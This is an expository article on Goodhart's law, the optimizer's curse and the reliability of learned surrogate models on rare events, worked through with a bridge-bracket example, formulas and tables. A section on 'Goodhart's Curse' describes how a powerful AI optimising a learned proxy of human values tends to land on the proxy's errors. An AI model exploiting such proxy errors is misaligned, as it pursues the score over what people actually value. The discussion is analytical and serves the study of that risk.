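# Goodhart's law and the reliability of learned models on rare events

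## Learned models, rare events and selection

A learned model is a function fitted to data to stand in for a quantity that is impractical or impossible to measure at every input. Forecasters use learned models to predict the weather, protein engineers use them to rank candidate sequences, and AI companies use them to predict which chatbot answer a person would prefer. When the model replaces a simulation or physical test, engineers call it a surrogate. A learned model can be accurate on average and badly wrong about rare events. These errors matter because many of the most useful questions concern extremes, such as the strongest possible design or the chance of a collapse. Much of the debate over learned models and rare events starts from Goodhart's law, a maxim from monetary economics that a measure loses its value once people select for high scores on it.

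Suppose an engineer wants to know the load at which a steel bracket in a bridge will fail. A laboratory can measure this load only by loading the bracket until it breaks, so the engineer has the laboratory break 2,000 brackets and fits a model to the results. The model takes a description of a bracket (thickness, weld depth, grade of steel, age) and predicts its failure load in kilonewtons. From then on, the engineer uses the model instead of testing.

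### Average error and rare inputs

Training picks, from a large family of functions, the one with the smallest average error on the examples. With squared error, a common choice, the quantity to minimise is

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where xᵢ describes the i-th bracket, yᵢ is its measured failure load and f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction. Statisticians call this procedure empirical risk minimisation. Every example counts equally, so a kind of input counts in proportion to how often it turns up.

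A kind of bracket that turns up once in a million adds almost nothing to a model's average error. Suppose the model is typically off by 5 kN on ordinary brackets and by 500 kN on some one-in-a-million kind, perhaps very thin plates with a flawed weld. The squared errors are 25 and 250,000. Weighted by a millionth, the rare brackets add 0.25 to an average of 25, or one per cent. An engineer who compared two models by average error could easily choose the one that is disastrous on thin plates. *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs* (2026) gives a general version of this calculation, in which the expected loss is a weighted sum of a typical part and an extreme part. The weight of the extreme part vanishes as the threshold for "extreme" rises, so standard algorithms favour the bulk of the data.

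Testing on fresh data does not help much, because fresh data have the same gap. The chance of finding at least one one-in-a-million bracket is 0.2 per cent among 2,000 chosen at random, and still under 10 per cent among 100,000. Training on the extremes alone is also difficult. *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* (2025), a survey of learning theory for extremes, warns that a training set restricted to the tail may be too small to learn from, while ordinary training on the whole set does not guarantee good performance there. If the model is wrong about thin plates, which the arithmetic does not prove, training would do little to correct the error and ordinary testing would do little to reveal it.

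Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, prove a lower bound on the error in a model's output distribution. They assume that the training data contain no examples from an extreme set E, and that the model's net error over E is larger than its net error over ordinary inputs. The Wasserstein distance between the model's output distribution and the true one (the least work needed to reshape one into the other) is then at least (1 − C) times the net error over E, where C, a number below 1, is the ratio of the ordinary error to the extreme one. Accuracy on ordinary inputs therefore cannot make up for the error over E. The theorem assumes that the error over E is larger, so it does not establish how often this is true of real models.

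How reliable a learned model is on rare inputs depends much on whether its training data cover them. A model's training support is the region of inputs where the training data are dense enough to constrain it. In *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) explain why flexible models such as neural networks do well inside that region and often degrade quickly outside it. Such models make almost no assumptions about the process behind the data, so they can fit complicated patterns where examples are plentiful, but their behaviour is arbitrary where there are none. Any statistical guarantee outside the training support needs further assumptions. Rare inputs usually lie outside the training support, but they don't have to. If the laboratory had deliberately broken 200 thin, flawed brackets, such brackets would lie within the training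 support, even though they would still be one in a million on real bridges.

### Three kinds of query

The engineer may want to find, among all possible brackets, the design with the highest predicted failure load. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for doing this kind of search with a fixed set of old measurements and no chance to test anything new. Protein engineers and materials scientists often work under that restriction because each measurement is expensive. According to *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026), the key difficulty is that the data may include few or no designs like the best ones, and optimising the model can drive the search into regions where its predictions are unreliable.

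The engineer may instead want to estimate the probability that a bracket on a real bridge will fail under a given load. If g(x) is the bracket's strength minus the load on it, the bracket fails when g(x) ≤ 0, and the failure probability is P(g(x) ≤ 0) when x follows the stated distribution of brackets. The straightforward way to estimate this is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many inputs at random, computes g for each and counts the share that fail. Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation*, note that the number of draws needed grows roughly as one over the failure probability. If that probability is one in a million, an estimate with a standard error of ten per cent takes about 100 million draws, far more brackets than any laboratory could test. A learned model can make that many predictions with little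 computation, so the engineer counts predicted failures instead. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on how well the model separates brackets that hold from brackets that break.

A request for examples is different again: what do brackets that fail below 300 kN look like? This calls for a generative model, which draws new samples resembling its training data, and it conditions that model on an unlikely event. Bayes' rule gives

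p(x | y) ∝ p(x) p(y | x)

so the probability of bracket x, given the event y, is proportional to how common the bracket is times how likely such a bracket is to show the event. In one family of methods that Kim and colleagues describe, a generative model supplies p(x) and a learned predictor supplies p(y | x). When y is unlikely, the engineer may be using both factors outside their training support.

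*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a small example of a generative model's extreme outputs. It examines the language model completions that scored highest on a readability index. These completions were well beyond the range of the training text and highly repetitive (in one, a friend is named "Trurururu"). No human would have written them, yet the model assigned them high probability.

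### Selection and its strength

Selection means picking inputs or outputs because the model scores them highly. The score is then a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the engineer cares about, here the true failure load.

The simplest way to select is by threshold: keep every design whose predicted failure load is at least c. Best-of-n sampling draws n designs at random and keeps the one with the highest prediction. Gradient ascent starts from a known design and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the prediction fastest,

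xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η ∇f(xₜ)

where η sets the size of each step.

Selection is stronger when a smaller fraction of samples survives it. The usual measure of its strength is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the selected distribution q from the original distribution p. This is the average of ln(q/p) over samples from q, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. When selection keeps only samples above a threshold, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the surviving fraction, according to a post by OpenAI on the mathematics of Goodhart's law. Keeping the top thousandth therefore gives a divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and keeping the top millionth gives 13.8 nats.

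For best-of-n the standard formula is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. That is one nat less than the threshold figure, because the best of 1,000 draws lies in the true top thousandth only about 63 per cent of the time. The derivation, which *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) sets out, needs nothing but ranks. Replace each design's score by its rank u on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a random draw is uniform on that scale. The highest of n such ranks has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density works out at ln n − (n − 1)/n.

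*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, although many papers treat it as exact. In its counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n returns the higher-scoring output almost every time, and the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when the n draws are unlikely to contain repeats, which is a fair assumption for long texts or for designs with continuous dimensions.

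Best-of-n can apply only modest pressure because the logarithm grows slowly. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the generating model itself to raise the proxy score. In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI typically reached about 10 nats this way before the true objective began to fall. Reaching 10 nats with best-of-n would take an n of about 60,000. Gradient ascent has no comparable formula because it discards no samples, so there is no surviving fraction to count. The step size and the number of steps determine how far it travels, and nothing in the update rule stops it at the edge of the training support.

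### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in a paper on monetary management in the United Kingdom, that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalised the point into its familiar form, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Neither wording specifies a mechanism, but Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

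Regressional Goodhart is the simplest form of Goodhart's law, and it affects every imperfect proxy. If the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, selecting for high proxy scores also selects for high noise, so the selected options' true values tend to be lower than their scores. A closely related effect in decision analysis is the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimated value tends to be overestimated.

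Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. The model may have been too simple to describe that region, or the region may follow different rules, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A bracket model trained only on thick plates, which yield slowly, could fail this way on thin plates that buckle.

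Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene on the system. If well-maintained bridges tend to have both fresh paint and sound steel, a model may learn to predict strength from paint. Repainting a rusty bracket would then raise its predicted strength without making it any stronger.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. For example, a supplier who knows how the engineer's model scores brackets can design cheap brackets to score well.

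Selection alone is enough to produce the regressional and extremal variants, and arguments about learned models and rare events rely mostly on these two. Researchers who accept all this still disagree about how far to trust a model's prediction of an extreme. Some distrust it by default, arguing that a question about extremes picks out the inputs where data were thin and errors are large. Others say trust should depend on how the errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results in which selection stays useful as long as the goal has a heavier tail than the error, meaning that its large values are less rare, but can become harmful when the error has the heavier tail. Still others hold that the estimates can be corrected. The method of Li and Xiu (2010), in *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models*, relies on the surrogate for clear cases but runs the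 true simulation wherever the surrogate places an input close to the line between safety and failure. Gaymann and colleagues take this method as their starting point.

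## The case for distrust: selection finds the model's errors

The case for distrusting a learned model's extreme predictions by default applies even to a good model, as long as the model makes some errors and someone picks the inputs with the highest predictions. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, worked out the consequences for business decisions in which an analyst estimates the value of several investments and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

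### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an executive must choose among n options. She does not know option i's true value, μᵢ, but she has an unbiased estimate of it, Vᵢ. Unbiased means that if the analysts repeated their work many times, the average of Vᵢ would equal μᵢ. She chooses the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is V*, and the option's true value is μ*. Her expected disappointment, E[V* − μ*], is never negative, and it is positive whenever errors can change which option ranks first.

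Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let j be the option that is truly best. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as Vⱼ, because the executive picked the highest estimate, and its true value is no higher than μⱼ. Therefore

V* − μ* ≥ Vⱼ − μⱼ

The estimates don't affect which option is truly best, so the right-hand side averages zero and the left-hand side averages zero or more.

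For a sense of the size, take three options that are all truly worth zero, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of three such estimates averages 0.85, so the executive expects 0.85 and gets nothing. With four options the figure is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. For larger n there is a convenient bound. For any positive number t,

exp(t·E[V*]) ≤ E[exp(t·V*)] ≤ n·exp(t²/2)

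The left-hand step uses Jensen's inequality, and the right-hand step replaces the largest of n positive terms by their sum. Taking logarithms gives E[V*] ≤ (ln n)/t + t/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n).

| Number of equal options | Expected disappointment (in standard deviations of error) | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
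| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The bound is always somewhat too high, but it shows how slowly the disappointment grows. The strength of the selection in nats is roughly ln n, so the disappointment grows with about the square root of that strength.

Expected disappointment is greatest when the options have equal true values, because there is no best option to find. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ, and found that disappointment falls as Δ grows. A simulation error made their published figures fall too fast, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. The corrected expected disappointment at Δ = 1 is 0.54 standard deviations, up from 0.22. At Δ = 2 it is 0.21, up from 0.05, even though an executive would pick the best option 92 per cent of the time.

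Correlated errors also weaken the curse. Suppose two options have equal value and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time. If both estimates always err together, it is too high 50 per cent of the time and the average disappointment is zero. Learned models tend to make similar errors on similar inputs, so ten thousand brackets that differ by fractions of a millimetre amount to far fewer than ten thousand independent options. The curse is therefore stronger in a search over varied designs than in a search over near-copies.

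Applying the result to a learned model also requires deciding what "unbiased" means, because a trained model returns the same prediction for the same bracket every time. A comment on the essay *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* suggests treating the trained model as one draw from all the models the training process might have produced. Under this definition, the model is unbiased if the predictions of those possible models average to the truth at each input. The engineer has only one of these models, and its errors are fixed, so querying it again does not average them out.

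Training is also a selection of this kind. The engineer's algorithm chose one function from a large family because it had the lowest error on 2,000 brackets, so its error on those brackets will tend to understate its error on new ones. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this optimistic bias from Jensen's inequality and links the optimizer's curse to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely. If the engineer then uses the model to pick a bracket, the curse applies a second time.

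### Why thin data make it worse

So far every estimate has had the same spread of error. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows what changes when the spreads differ. There are ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of how many coins it holds. One estimate, 50, is exact. The other nine could be wrong by as much as 19 coins either way, and the highest of them is 60. Choosing the highest estimate means taking the box marked 60, but that estimate is probably much too high because it is the highest of nine very noisy ones. In the example, all nine noisy boxes held 45 coins, fewer than the box marked 50.

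A learned model's estimates are noisier for inputs with little training data, which correspond to the noisy boxes. Suppose the engineer scores 10,000 candidate brackets, measuring strength relative to the average bracket in standard deviations of true strength, so that true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model's errors are normal and independent, with mean 0. Their standard deviation is 0.2 for the 9,900 candidates well inside the training support and 3 for the other 100, which are unusual designs with few similar examples in the training data.

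This model is excellent by ordinary standards. Across all 10,000 candidates, its root-mean-square error is 0.36 and its predictions correlate at about 0.94 with the true strengths.

But the highest-scoring design comes from the 100 poorly supported ones more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A score is a true value plus an error, so the variances of the two add. Scores of the poorly supported designs have a standard deviation of √(1 + 9), or 3.16. The highest of 100 normal draws averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of these scores averages about 7.9. Scores of the 9,900 well-supported designs have a standard deviation of only 1.02, and the best of them averages 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.9.

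A design's expected true value is its score multiplied by the share of the score variance that comes from real differences in strength. For the poorly supported designs that share is 1/10, so the winner, which scored 7.9, has an expected true value of about 0.8. For the well-supported designs the share is 1/1.04, and the best of them has an expected true value of about 3.8. The engineer has chosen a bracket only modestly better than average over one near the top of the true ranking.

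This happens because the errors are spread unevenly across candidates, and it has little to do with their overall size. If every candidate's error had a standard deviation of 0.36, the average error would be the same, and the winner would have a true value of about 3.6.

Scoring more candidates makes the engineer's pick worse over a wide range of search sizes. If she scored only ten random candidates from the same population, she would probably draw no poorly supported designs, and her pick would be worth about 1.5 on average. With 10,000 candidates, her pick is worth 0.8. She would have to score tens of millions before her pick was worth about 1.5 again.

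*Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* reports a simulation with a similar pattern. A stock trader uses a computer to forecast her profit at random moments in the coming month and sells at the moment with the highest forecast. The forecasts are unbiased, but their noise grows for later dates. More forecasts always raised her average profit when there was no noise, but lowered it when there was, because the highest forecast increasingly came from late in the month, where the noise was greatest. With enough noisy forecasts, she did worse than by selling at random. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, finds the same effect in a toy model of charitable giving. Speculative and well-tested projects had the same distribution of true benefits, but the estimates for the speculative ones had four times the error. Picking the highest estimate meant choosing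 a speculative project 93 per cent of the time, usually wrongly, and ignoring speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives.

### The estimate and the choice

A natural objection is that the curse biases the estimate but doesn't affect the choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the optimizer isn't making bad decisions, but a naive estimate of how well those decisions will turn out is too optimistic. If the model returned only a ranking, there would be no estimates to disappoint anyone, yet an engineer who followed the ranking would pick the same bracket as before.

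The objection is right when all the errors have the same spread and the engineer has no other reason to favour one candidate over another. The expected true value then rises with the score in the same way for every candidate, so the candidate with the highest score still has the highest expected true value. But an engineer who must post a weight limit on a bridge needs an accurate estimate of the load it can carry as well as the ranking.

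The objection fails in the 10,000-candidate example because the ranking itself is wrong. A score of 7.9 from the poorly supported group is worth less than a score of 1 from the well-supported group. The damage can be larger than in that example, where the poorly supported designs were no worse on average than the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, imagines ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100. Choosing the action with the highest estimate results in a loss about nine times in ten, compared with half the time for a random choice.

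### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law under the name Goodhart's Curse. Let V now be what people truly value and U a proxy for it that a powerful AI system has learned. Even if U is accurate nearly everywhere, a system that searches for the highest U will tend to find the places where U exceeds V, because an upward error raises U just as effectively as real value does. This can happen without the system intending to exploit the errors. A more capable system searches a larger space of actions, so it is likely to reach errors that a weaker one would miss. Yudkowsky therefore expects small mistakes in a learned goal to become serious under strong optimisation, although he acknowledges that nobody has worked out the exact conditions.

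The argument can mislead, because selection can inflate the estimate without making the choice worse. If U and V are jointly normal and positively correlated, the action with the highest U tends to have a lower V than its score suggests, but it is still the best available bet for a high V. Goodhart's Curse ruins the choice as well as the estimate only under further conditions, such as the uneven errors in the bracket example or a relation between U and V that breaks down at the extremes (the extremal variant that Manheim and Garrabrant describe).

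### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy along with the diagnosis. An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value. The person choosing is in the opposite position, because she has the estimate in front of her and wants to know the average true value behind estimates like it. Bayes' rule converts one into the other, provided that she has a prior, a distribution describing how she expects true values to be spread before she sees any estimates. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the error is normal with standard deviation σ, then

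E[μ | V] = m + α(V − m), where α = 1/(1 + σ²/τ²)

The formula pulls each estimate towards the prior mean, and it pulls harder when the error is large. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

In the bracket example, m is 0 and τ is 1. For the poorly supported designs, α is 0.1, and shrinkage reduces the winning score from 7.9 to 0.8. For the well-supported designs, α is 0.96, and 3.9 becomes 3.8. Ranking by the shrunken scores, the engineer now picks the well-supported bracket, and its estimate is correct on average. A poorly supported design would need a raw score of nearly 38, about twelve standard deviations above the mean, to rank above it.

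Shrunken estimates also remain correct on average after selection, provided the prior is correct. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) simulates 10,000 experiments of the kind that online companies use to test product changes, and keeps only those whose estimated effect is statistically significant. The raw estimates from these experiments are too high on average, but the shrunken estimates have no average error at any threshold, because shrinkage already accounts for all the information used in the selection. The simulation supplies the correct prior by construction. In an earlier version of the paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so under selection.

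*Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants an accurate value for the winner or wants to limit her regret over the choice.

### Flaws in the correction

Yudkowsky replies to the Bayesian remedy that a wide search will find flaws in the prior and the variance estimates, just as it found flaws in the original scores. The shrunken score is a better proxy, but it is still a proxy, and the top candidates are now those whose scores were shrunk too little.

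In the bracket example, an engineer who knows only the model's average error, 0.36, would shrink every score by the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose instead that she recognises the 100 unusual designs but believes their errors have a standard deviation of 1, when it is 3. She halves their scores. The winner's 7.9 becomes about 4.0, which still beats 3.8, so she builds a bracket truly worth 0.8.

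Now suppose that she has the correct figure of 3 but mistakes ten of the 100 unusual designs for well-supported ones. Those ten make up only one in a thousand of all the candidates, but one of them ranks first about two times in three. When that happens, its true value is about 0.6 on average.

The prior can also be wrong. With α at 0.1, nine-tenths of the shrunken estimate comes from the prior mean and a tenth from the model. If thin plates are on average one unit weaker than the engineer's prior assumes, her estimates for them will be 0.9 units too high, and she has little data on broken thin plates to correct them. *AISC team report*, from the research programme AI Safety Camp, argues more generally that the best-looking actions usually lie away from the regions with plenty of data, so an optimiser always depends heavily on prior assumptions about how reliable its proxy is.

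*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, examines the assumption behind the remedy. Bayesian guarantees usually require at least one of the hypotheses under consideration to be exactly true, which Demski thinks is unrealistic when the world is much more complicated than the model. He gives more credit to calibration, which means checking past estimates against outcomes and adjusting until they are neither too high nor too low on average. An engineer who has built many top-scoring brackets and seen most of them fall short will learn to discount such scores. Calibration therefore helps considerably with ordinary random error, but much less with extreme values, because the engineer has rarely or never seen how predictions that high turn out.

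Someone who distrusts extreme predictions by default can skip precise corrections and refuse to consider poorly supported candidates. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell recommended roughly this in 2011, in a post that readers quote under *The best cause will disappoint you*. He argued that people can rarely make the Bayesian adjustment well by explicit calculation, that most attempts adjust far too little, and that strong evidence of a large benefit is generally preferable to weak evidence of an enormous one. In the bracket example, this crude rule works as well as the exact formula. An engineer who discards all 100 unusual designs ends up with the same bracket, worth 3.8, without needing to know whether their errors have a standard deviation of 3 or 30. But she still has to identify the unusual designs, and any she misses will cause the same trouble as before.

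The rule does almost no harm here because the unusual designs were no better on average than the others. It would do a lot of harm if the strongest brackets were mostly unusual types, and engineers often search with a model because they hope to find something better than anything in their data.

### Are the errors unavoidable?

The argument so far has assumed that the model has errors for selection to find. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that every trained model does, whatever its designers do. Let L(f) be the average error of a function f over all the inputs it will meet in use. Let f* be the best possible function, f₁ the best function in the family that the model can represent, f₂ the function in that family with the lowest error on the training data, and f̂ the function that training actually returns. Then

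L(f̂) − L(f*) = [L(f̂) − L(f₂)] + [L(f₂) − L(f₁)] + [L(f₁) − L(f*)]

The first bracketed term is the optimisation error, which arises because the training algorithm stops before it finds the best fit. The second is the estimation error, which arises because 2,000 brackets are only a sample of all brackets. The third is the approximation error, which arises because a finite model cannot represent every function. All three errors occur in practice, so the paper concludes that a trained model almost surely falls short of its objective.

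This conclusion is sound for any realistic model, though the paper's assumption that all three terms are non-negative is too strong. The optimisation error can be negative, because f₂ is the best function on the training data but may not be the best on new data. Engineers often stop training early for this reason. The total still cannot fall below zero, and it equals zero only if training happens to return a function as good as f*.

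However, a positive total establishes very little about extremes, because L is an average that rare inputs barely affect. It also doesn't show whether errors on those inputs push predictions up or down. The paper gets from unavoidable error to serious failure by contrasting heavy-tailed goals, where selection stays useful, with heavy-tailed errors, where it can do harm. Researchers including El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, have proved such results only for particular families of distributions.

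We can only assume which case applies to a real system. *Take Goodhart Seriously* calls the harmful case a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, arguing that human preferences have many dimensions and a proxy leaves many of them unconstrained, so the gap between the proxy and the true goal can grow in many directions. It adds that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal, and concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. The argument from many dimensions is reasonable but not a proof, and not knowing how the tail behaves is equally compatible with a harmless tail.

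The paper's setting also differs from the engineer's in two ways. The paper analyses the selection of whole models during training, while the engineer selects inputs to a finished model. Its claim that the breaking point is impossible to locate also depends on a goal that nobody can measure, whereas an engineer who doubts the top-scoring bracket can build one and load it until it fails.

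## Is asking about a rare event also a form of selection?

The optimizer's curse affects someone who picks the option with the highest estimate. An engineer who asks how often brackets fail, or asks a generative model for examples of weak brackets, isn't picking an option. But the answers to both questions also depend on a few inputs with extreme predictions, so part of the argument about choosing still applies, even if the model is accurate. The argument is less useful for predicting whether the answer will be too high or too low.

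### How a threshold selects

As before, let g(x) be a bracket's strength minus the load on it, so that the bracket fails when g(x) ≤ 0, and let p(x) describe how common each kind of bracket is. The failure probability is

P = ∫ 1[g(x) ≤ 0] p(x) dx

where 1[g(x) ≤ 0] equals 1 for a bracket that fails and 0 for one that holds. The integral covers every bracket, but only the failing ones add anything to it. When the engineer replaces g with a learned model ĝ, only the brackets that the model predicts will fail add anything. If those are 2.9 brackets in 10 million, the threshold has applied about 15 nats of selection, slightly more than keeping the top millionth.

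The error in the estimate has two parts:

P̂ − P = P(ĝ ≤ 0 < g) − P(g ≤ 0 < ĝ)

The first term is the probability of a false alarm, in which the model predicts that a sound bracket will fail. The second is the probability of a missed failure. False alarms raise the estimate and missed failures lower it.

If the engineer builds the bracket with the highest predicted strength, she passes over brackets that the model underrates, so their errors don't contribute to her disappointment. She experiences only the error on the bracket she builds, which tends to be an overestimate. But when she estimates a probability, the underrated cases count as well, because each one is missing from the total.

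### When small errors are harmless

A very accurate surrogate can still give a bad estimate of the failure probability. Li and Xiu give two examples. In the simpler one, the true g is 0 for every input, and failure means that g is strictly below 0, so the true failure probability is 0. The surrogate returns −1/N for every input. As N grows, the surrogate's error vanishes everywhere, but its predictions are always negative, so the estimated failure probability stays at 1. If the surrogate is a sine wave of height 1/N instead, the estimate is about 1/2.

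In the other counterexample, x is uniform between −1 and 1. The true g is −1 when x is negative and 0 when x is positive, so half of all inputs fail. Li and Xiu approximate this step with a sum of Legendre polynomials, and the mean squared error tends to zero as they add terms. But a finite sum of polynomials is smooth and cannot reproduce a jump, so the approximation ripples around the true value. The predictions for negative x stay negative despite the ripples, but about half of the predictions for positive x fall below zero. The surrogate therefore gives a failure probability of about 3/4 instead of 1/2.

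Both counterexamples put a large share of inputs exactly on the boundary between safety and failure, where even a tiny error can change how an input is classified. Neither involves a rare event. Real brackets vary continuously in strength, and hardly any have a margin of exactly zero. Li and Xiu have shown that an accurate surrogate can still misjudge failures, which is why their own method runs the true simulation near the boundary. They haven't shown that accurate surrogates usually do so.

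Wagner, Latz and colleagues (2020), in *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models*, work out conditions under which a small error is safe. They study simulations that solve a physical equation approximately on a grid. One application is the risk that radioactive particles from a waste repository travel through the ground and reach people. Suppose the approximation is never wrong by more than ε at any input. It can then put an input on the wrong side of the line only if the true g is within ε of zero, so

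|P̂ − P| ≤ P(−ε < g ≤ ε)

If g has no lump of probability near zero, the right-hand side shrinks in proportion to ε. This condition excludes both of Li and Xiu's counterexamples, because g is exactly zero for every input in the first and for half the inputs in the second.

A bound on the absolute error is still of limited use because failure probabilities are usually small, as Wagner and colleagues point out. An estimate within one in a thousand of the truth does not help an engineer if the true probability is one in a million. They therefore bound the relative error too. If g is linear in normally distributed inputs, failure is four standard deviations from the average, and the surrogate always makes brackets look stronger than they are, this bound is about 4.5 times ε, with ε measured in standard deviations of g. An error of 0.01 then changes the failure probability by at most about 4.5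 per cent. They prove a related bound for more general problems under further conditions, including that the failure region is convex.

A surrogate that always makes brackets look stronger can miss failures but cannot raise false alarms, so its estimate of the failure probability is never too high. If its error in g always goes the other way, making brackets look weaker, the estimate is never too low.

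An engineer also needs greater accuracy when the event is rarer. If a quantity is normally distributed and the threshold is five standard deviations from the mean, an error of 0.01 standard deviations at the threshold changes the estimated probability by about five per cent. An error of 0.5 standard deviations makes the estimate 12 times too high or 15 times too low, depending on the sign of the error.

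These results are reassuring for simulations, because a finer grid can reduce ε at every input. A learned model rarely has such an ε. Its measured error is an average, and its largest error outside the training support has no known limit.

### Noise raises the estimate and shrinkage lowers it

Let y be the stress on a bracket, measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose y is normally distributed and a bracket breaks when y exceeds 5. The true probability of a break is then about 2.9 in 10 million.

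A learned model might predict y plus independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The variance of its predictions is then 1 + 0.09, so their standard deviation is 1.044. A prediction of 5 is 4.79 standard deviations above the average prediction, and about 8.4 brackets in 10 million receive a higher one. This estimate of how often y exceeds 5 is 2.9 times the true rate.

The noise is as likely to lower a prediction as to raise it, but there are far more brackets just below the threshold than just above it. A stress of 4.7 is 20 times as common as a stress of 5.3. The noise therefore pushes many more predictions above the threshold than below it. The optimizer's curse has a similar cause, since upward errors are over-represented among the highest predictions.

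A model that returns exactly 0.9 times the true stress ranks every bracket correctly and explains 99 per cent of the variance in y, compared with 91 per cent for the noisy model. But its prediction exceeds 5 only when the true stress exceeds 5.56, which happens about 1.4 times in 100 million, so it underestimates the probability of a stress above 5 by a factor of 21.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | True probability above it | Noisy model's estimate | Shrunken model's estimate |
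|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 in 100 | 1.2 times too high | 1.7 times too low |
| 3 | 1.3 in 1,000 | 1.5 times too high | 3.1 times too low |
| 5 | 2.9 in 10 million | 2.9 times too high | 21 times too low |
| 7 | 1.3 in a trillion | 7.9 times too high | 350 times too low |

An engineer who compared the two models by average error would prefer the shrunken one, which gives the worse estimate at every threshold in the table. Testing the models on common events would not prepare her for this either, because both are within a factor of two at a threshold of 2, and the gap widens as the event becomes rarer.

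The two kinds of error can also cancel. If a model returns 0.9 of the true value plus independent noise with a standard deviation of about 0.44, its predictions have the same spread as the true stresses, so it gives the right probability at every threshold. It does this even though it explains only 80 per cent of the variance.

### Why trained models tend to shrink

Shrinkage is common because models that minimize squared error predict averages. Suppose many brackets share a description but differ in ways it leaves out, such as a hidden crack. The single prediction with the lowest mean squared error for all of them is their average stress. A model that returns the average for each description has the lowest possible mean squared error, but its predictions vary less than the true stresses because averaging removes the differences within each group. The variance of its predictions equals the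 variance of the true stresses multiplied by the share of that variance the model explains.

If the description accounts for half of the variance in stress, and everything is normally distributed, the best predictor's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.71. An engineer who counts predictions above 5 will then underestimate the probability by a factor of about 370,000. More training would not fix this, because the model is already the best predictor. She has counted how often the average stress for a description exceeds 5, but she needs to know how often the stress itself does.

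Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, derives the effect for inputs that contain measurement error. Astronomers often train models to predict the properties of stars from their spectra, and the predictions tend to be too low for high values and too high for low ones. In the simplest case, a true input with standard deviation σ_range determines y through a straight line, and the measured input adds independent noise with standard deviation σₓ. Least-squares regression then recovers the true slope multiplied by

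λ = 1 / (1 + (σₓ/σ_range)²)

The noise spreads the measured inputs out horizontally, so the best-fitting line is flatter than the true one. λ is 0.99 when the noise is a tenth as large as the signal's spread, 0.9 when it is a third as large, and 0.5 when the two are equal. For a typical spectral feature, Ting estimates that these cases correspond to signal-to-noise ratios of about 100, 30 and 10. Distant stars in large surveys often have a ratio of about 10.

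Neither the sample size nor errors in y appear in the formula, so the shrinkage will not be removed by more data of the same quality or by more accurate measurement of y. In Ting's simulation, with 10,000 samples, perfectly measured y and true inputs spread evenly from −5 to 5, the predictions still shrank in line with the formula. A follow-up, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025), warns that people may wrongly blame the shrinkage on a shortage of extreme examples or on noisy labels. Such a shortage can cause other errors, but correcting it would not remove the shrinkage.

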